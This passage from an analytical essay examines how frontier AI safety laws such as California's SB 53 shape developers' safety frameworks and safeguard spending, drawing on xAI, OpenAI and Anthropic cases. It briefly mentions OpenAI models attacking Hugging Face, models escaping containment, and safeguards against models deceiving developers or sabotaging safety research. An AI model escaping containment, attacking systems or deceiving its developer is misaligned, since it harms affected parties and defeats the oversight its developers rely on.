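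Bullock's description of xAI's framework as "barebones" seems plausible, though he offers it as a passing example rather than a finding from a topic-by-topic comparison. xAI's August 2025 policy partly supports him, but it set two numerical limits that outsiders could check more easily than many of its rivals' promises. Still, a model could answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests and be dangerous, and that rate does not measure whether a thief could copy the model's weights.

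xAI also gave other companies a reason to avoid precise promises. Within weeks of publishing its policy, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in violation of the policy's terms, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. The watchdog AI Lab Watch had found the violation using the company's own documents. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI faced no penalty under it. A lawyer drafting a framework after January 2026 would have noticed that a specific promise is easier to catch a company breaking.

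The text of the laws gives developers this incentive to make vague promises. The changes since 2025 are consistent with that incentive but don't prove that it had any effect. Competition is a simpler explanation for dropping a promise to pause, and Bullock thinks xAI's competitors still describe their practices more fully than xAI does, even though they are under the same law.

### Alleged breaches of SB 53

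The best-known accusation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. Nolan reports that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place.

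OpenAI argued that its framework required these safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. It had no definitive test for such independence, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

The accusation looks serious, but it is not certain to be right. If a company can decide what its own promise means on the day it releases a model, the promise hardly binds it. If the clarification materially changed the framework, SB 53 also required OpenAI to publish an amended version with a justification, and a passage in a model's safety report may not qualify. But a court might accept OpenAI's reading if the original wording was unclear, particularly since SB 53 lets each developer write its own rules.

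The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known in this case by early December 2026. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

No one alleged that OpenAI breached SB 53's reporting duty over the Hugging Face attack. The attack injured no one, and KQED points out that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI said it had told law enforcement and other authorities anyway.

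At the time of the attack, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping containment. Other companies' models may not have escaped, or they may have escaped without the company noticing or disclosing it. A count of known incidents would therefore make the more open companies look less safe.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before the company sold shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty gives them some legal protection if they spend more on safeguards than would maximize profit, and it would remain if SB 53 were no longer in force. But it is a weak substitute for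 a safety law because outsiders can't sue to enforce it.

The filing also describes political risks to Anthropic's business. It warns of "disproportionate regulatory action" over the company's stance on AI safety, as reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes passages from the filing saying that the rules Anthropic supports could increase its compliance costs and slow its growth relative to competitors.

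Anthropic told investors that regulators had already used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny than "less transparent competitors" received. If openness draws closer scrutiny, a law that makes every large developer publish a framework protects the more open ones. Without one, each company would have more reason to publish less. This could help explain why Anthropic opposes blocking state laws without a rigorous federal replacement, a position that Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported in June.

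Anthropic also warned that a safety incident, "whether actual or perceived", could seriously damage its business. It faces that risk with or without SB 53, which supports the earlier estimate that state law is only a small part of the case for most safeguards.

These warnings are weak evidence of how much any of the risks affects spending. Companies list risks in a securities filing partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they have a reason to include even unlikely ones. They also want to attract investors, which gives them a reason to understate risks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but the company announced the training delay a month later.

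### What safeguards cost

Few figures on safeguard budgets are public. OpenAI said that its new controls for training and testing models had taken "substantial engineering work", used meaningful amounts of computing power, and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no dollar amounts and did not separate the cost of responding to the Hugging Face attack from the cost of complying with any law.

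In 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of a specific budget, pledging 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the research team never received that much before OpenAI disbanded it. The pledge was for research, not safeguards in the sense used here, but the reported shortfall is a reason to check what companies spend rather than rely on what they announce.

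Anthropic has reported better figures for one misuse filter. In early 2025, its researchers reported that the filter, which guards against dangerous requests, increased the computing needed to answer users by about 24 percent. A year later, they reported a newer design that added roughly 1 percent. Anthropic would have saved money by waiting for the cheaper filter, but it needed a filter for the model it released in May 2025. This supports the earlier argument that waiting has little value when a developer is about to release a dangerous model.

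Cash probably doesn't limit the largest developers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand and had committed about $800 billion to computing power. A $100 million security program would take less than 0.1 percent of its cash on hand. But Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could create a "moat" around companies such as OpenAI by imposing costs that newcomers struggle to afford.

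For the leading developers, lost research time may matter more than the money spent on safeguards. Doubt about whether a law will survive should have little effect on a safeguard whose main drawback is delay, because the developer can return to full speed as soon as the law falls and is not left with a half-used data center.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, after paying for stronger controls, it asked California to make the law require monitoring and security during development. This change may mean that a company supports a rule more readily once it has paid to meet it, but the attack and the resulting pressure from officials may explain it just as well.

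### Why the effect of legal doubt is hard to isolate

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies. If there are six, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of cutting back some safeguard in an ordinary year, there is an 11 percent chance that at least five will do so in the same year. So even if nearly all of them cut back safeguards, that would be weak evidence of a common cause, and weaker still if the companies were copying one another.

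There is also no comparison group. Fabrizio could compare states with and without a record of reversing their energy policies, but every leading American developer faces the same three state laws and the same Congress. Chinese developers work under different laws and have different customers. Smaller American companies escape the heavier state duties but also have fewer dangerous models and less money.

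In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill to preempt state frontier laws. On August 2 the European Commission gained the power to fine model developers. OpenAI then announced new controls. The timing also does little to show whether state law, the threat of a federal law, European fines or the attack prompted them.

The most useful data would be companies' internal budgets, dated and broken down by safeguard. A researcher could check whether planned spending changed in the days after surprising legal news, such as the collapse of the Blackburn–Cruz deal or the climate ruling of November 9. Doubt about whether the laws would survive should reduce spending on securing model weights beyond what companies need commercially, but leave most spending on filters unchanged. If both fell, a general shortage of money or a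 change in strategy would be a better explanation.

A survey could help at much lower cost. Researchers could ask the people who plan security at each developer to price the same data center twice, first under a law certain to last ten years and then under one with an even chance of ending in two. Answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable, as Barradale's survey of the wind industry shows, and respondents might exaggerate to influence policy. But their answers would at least concern only legal doubt.

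The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, which will test whether the wording of a state law changes what companies write. New York had opened registration for large developers by November 2026, according to the trade publication The Paypers. The main change for frameworks is that New York requires descriptions "in detail". If xAI publishes a much fuller framework for New York than it did for California, the new wording is the most likely reason.

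Readers still couldn't tell from a longer document whether the company had spent more on protection, and the Illinois audits that start in 2028 don't have to include budgets either.
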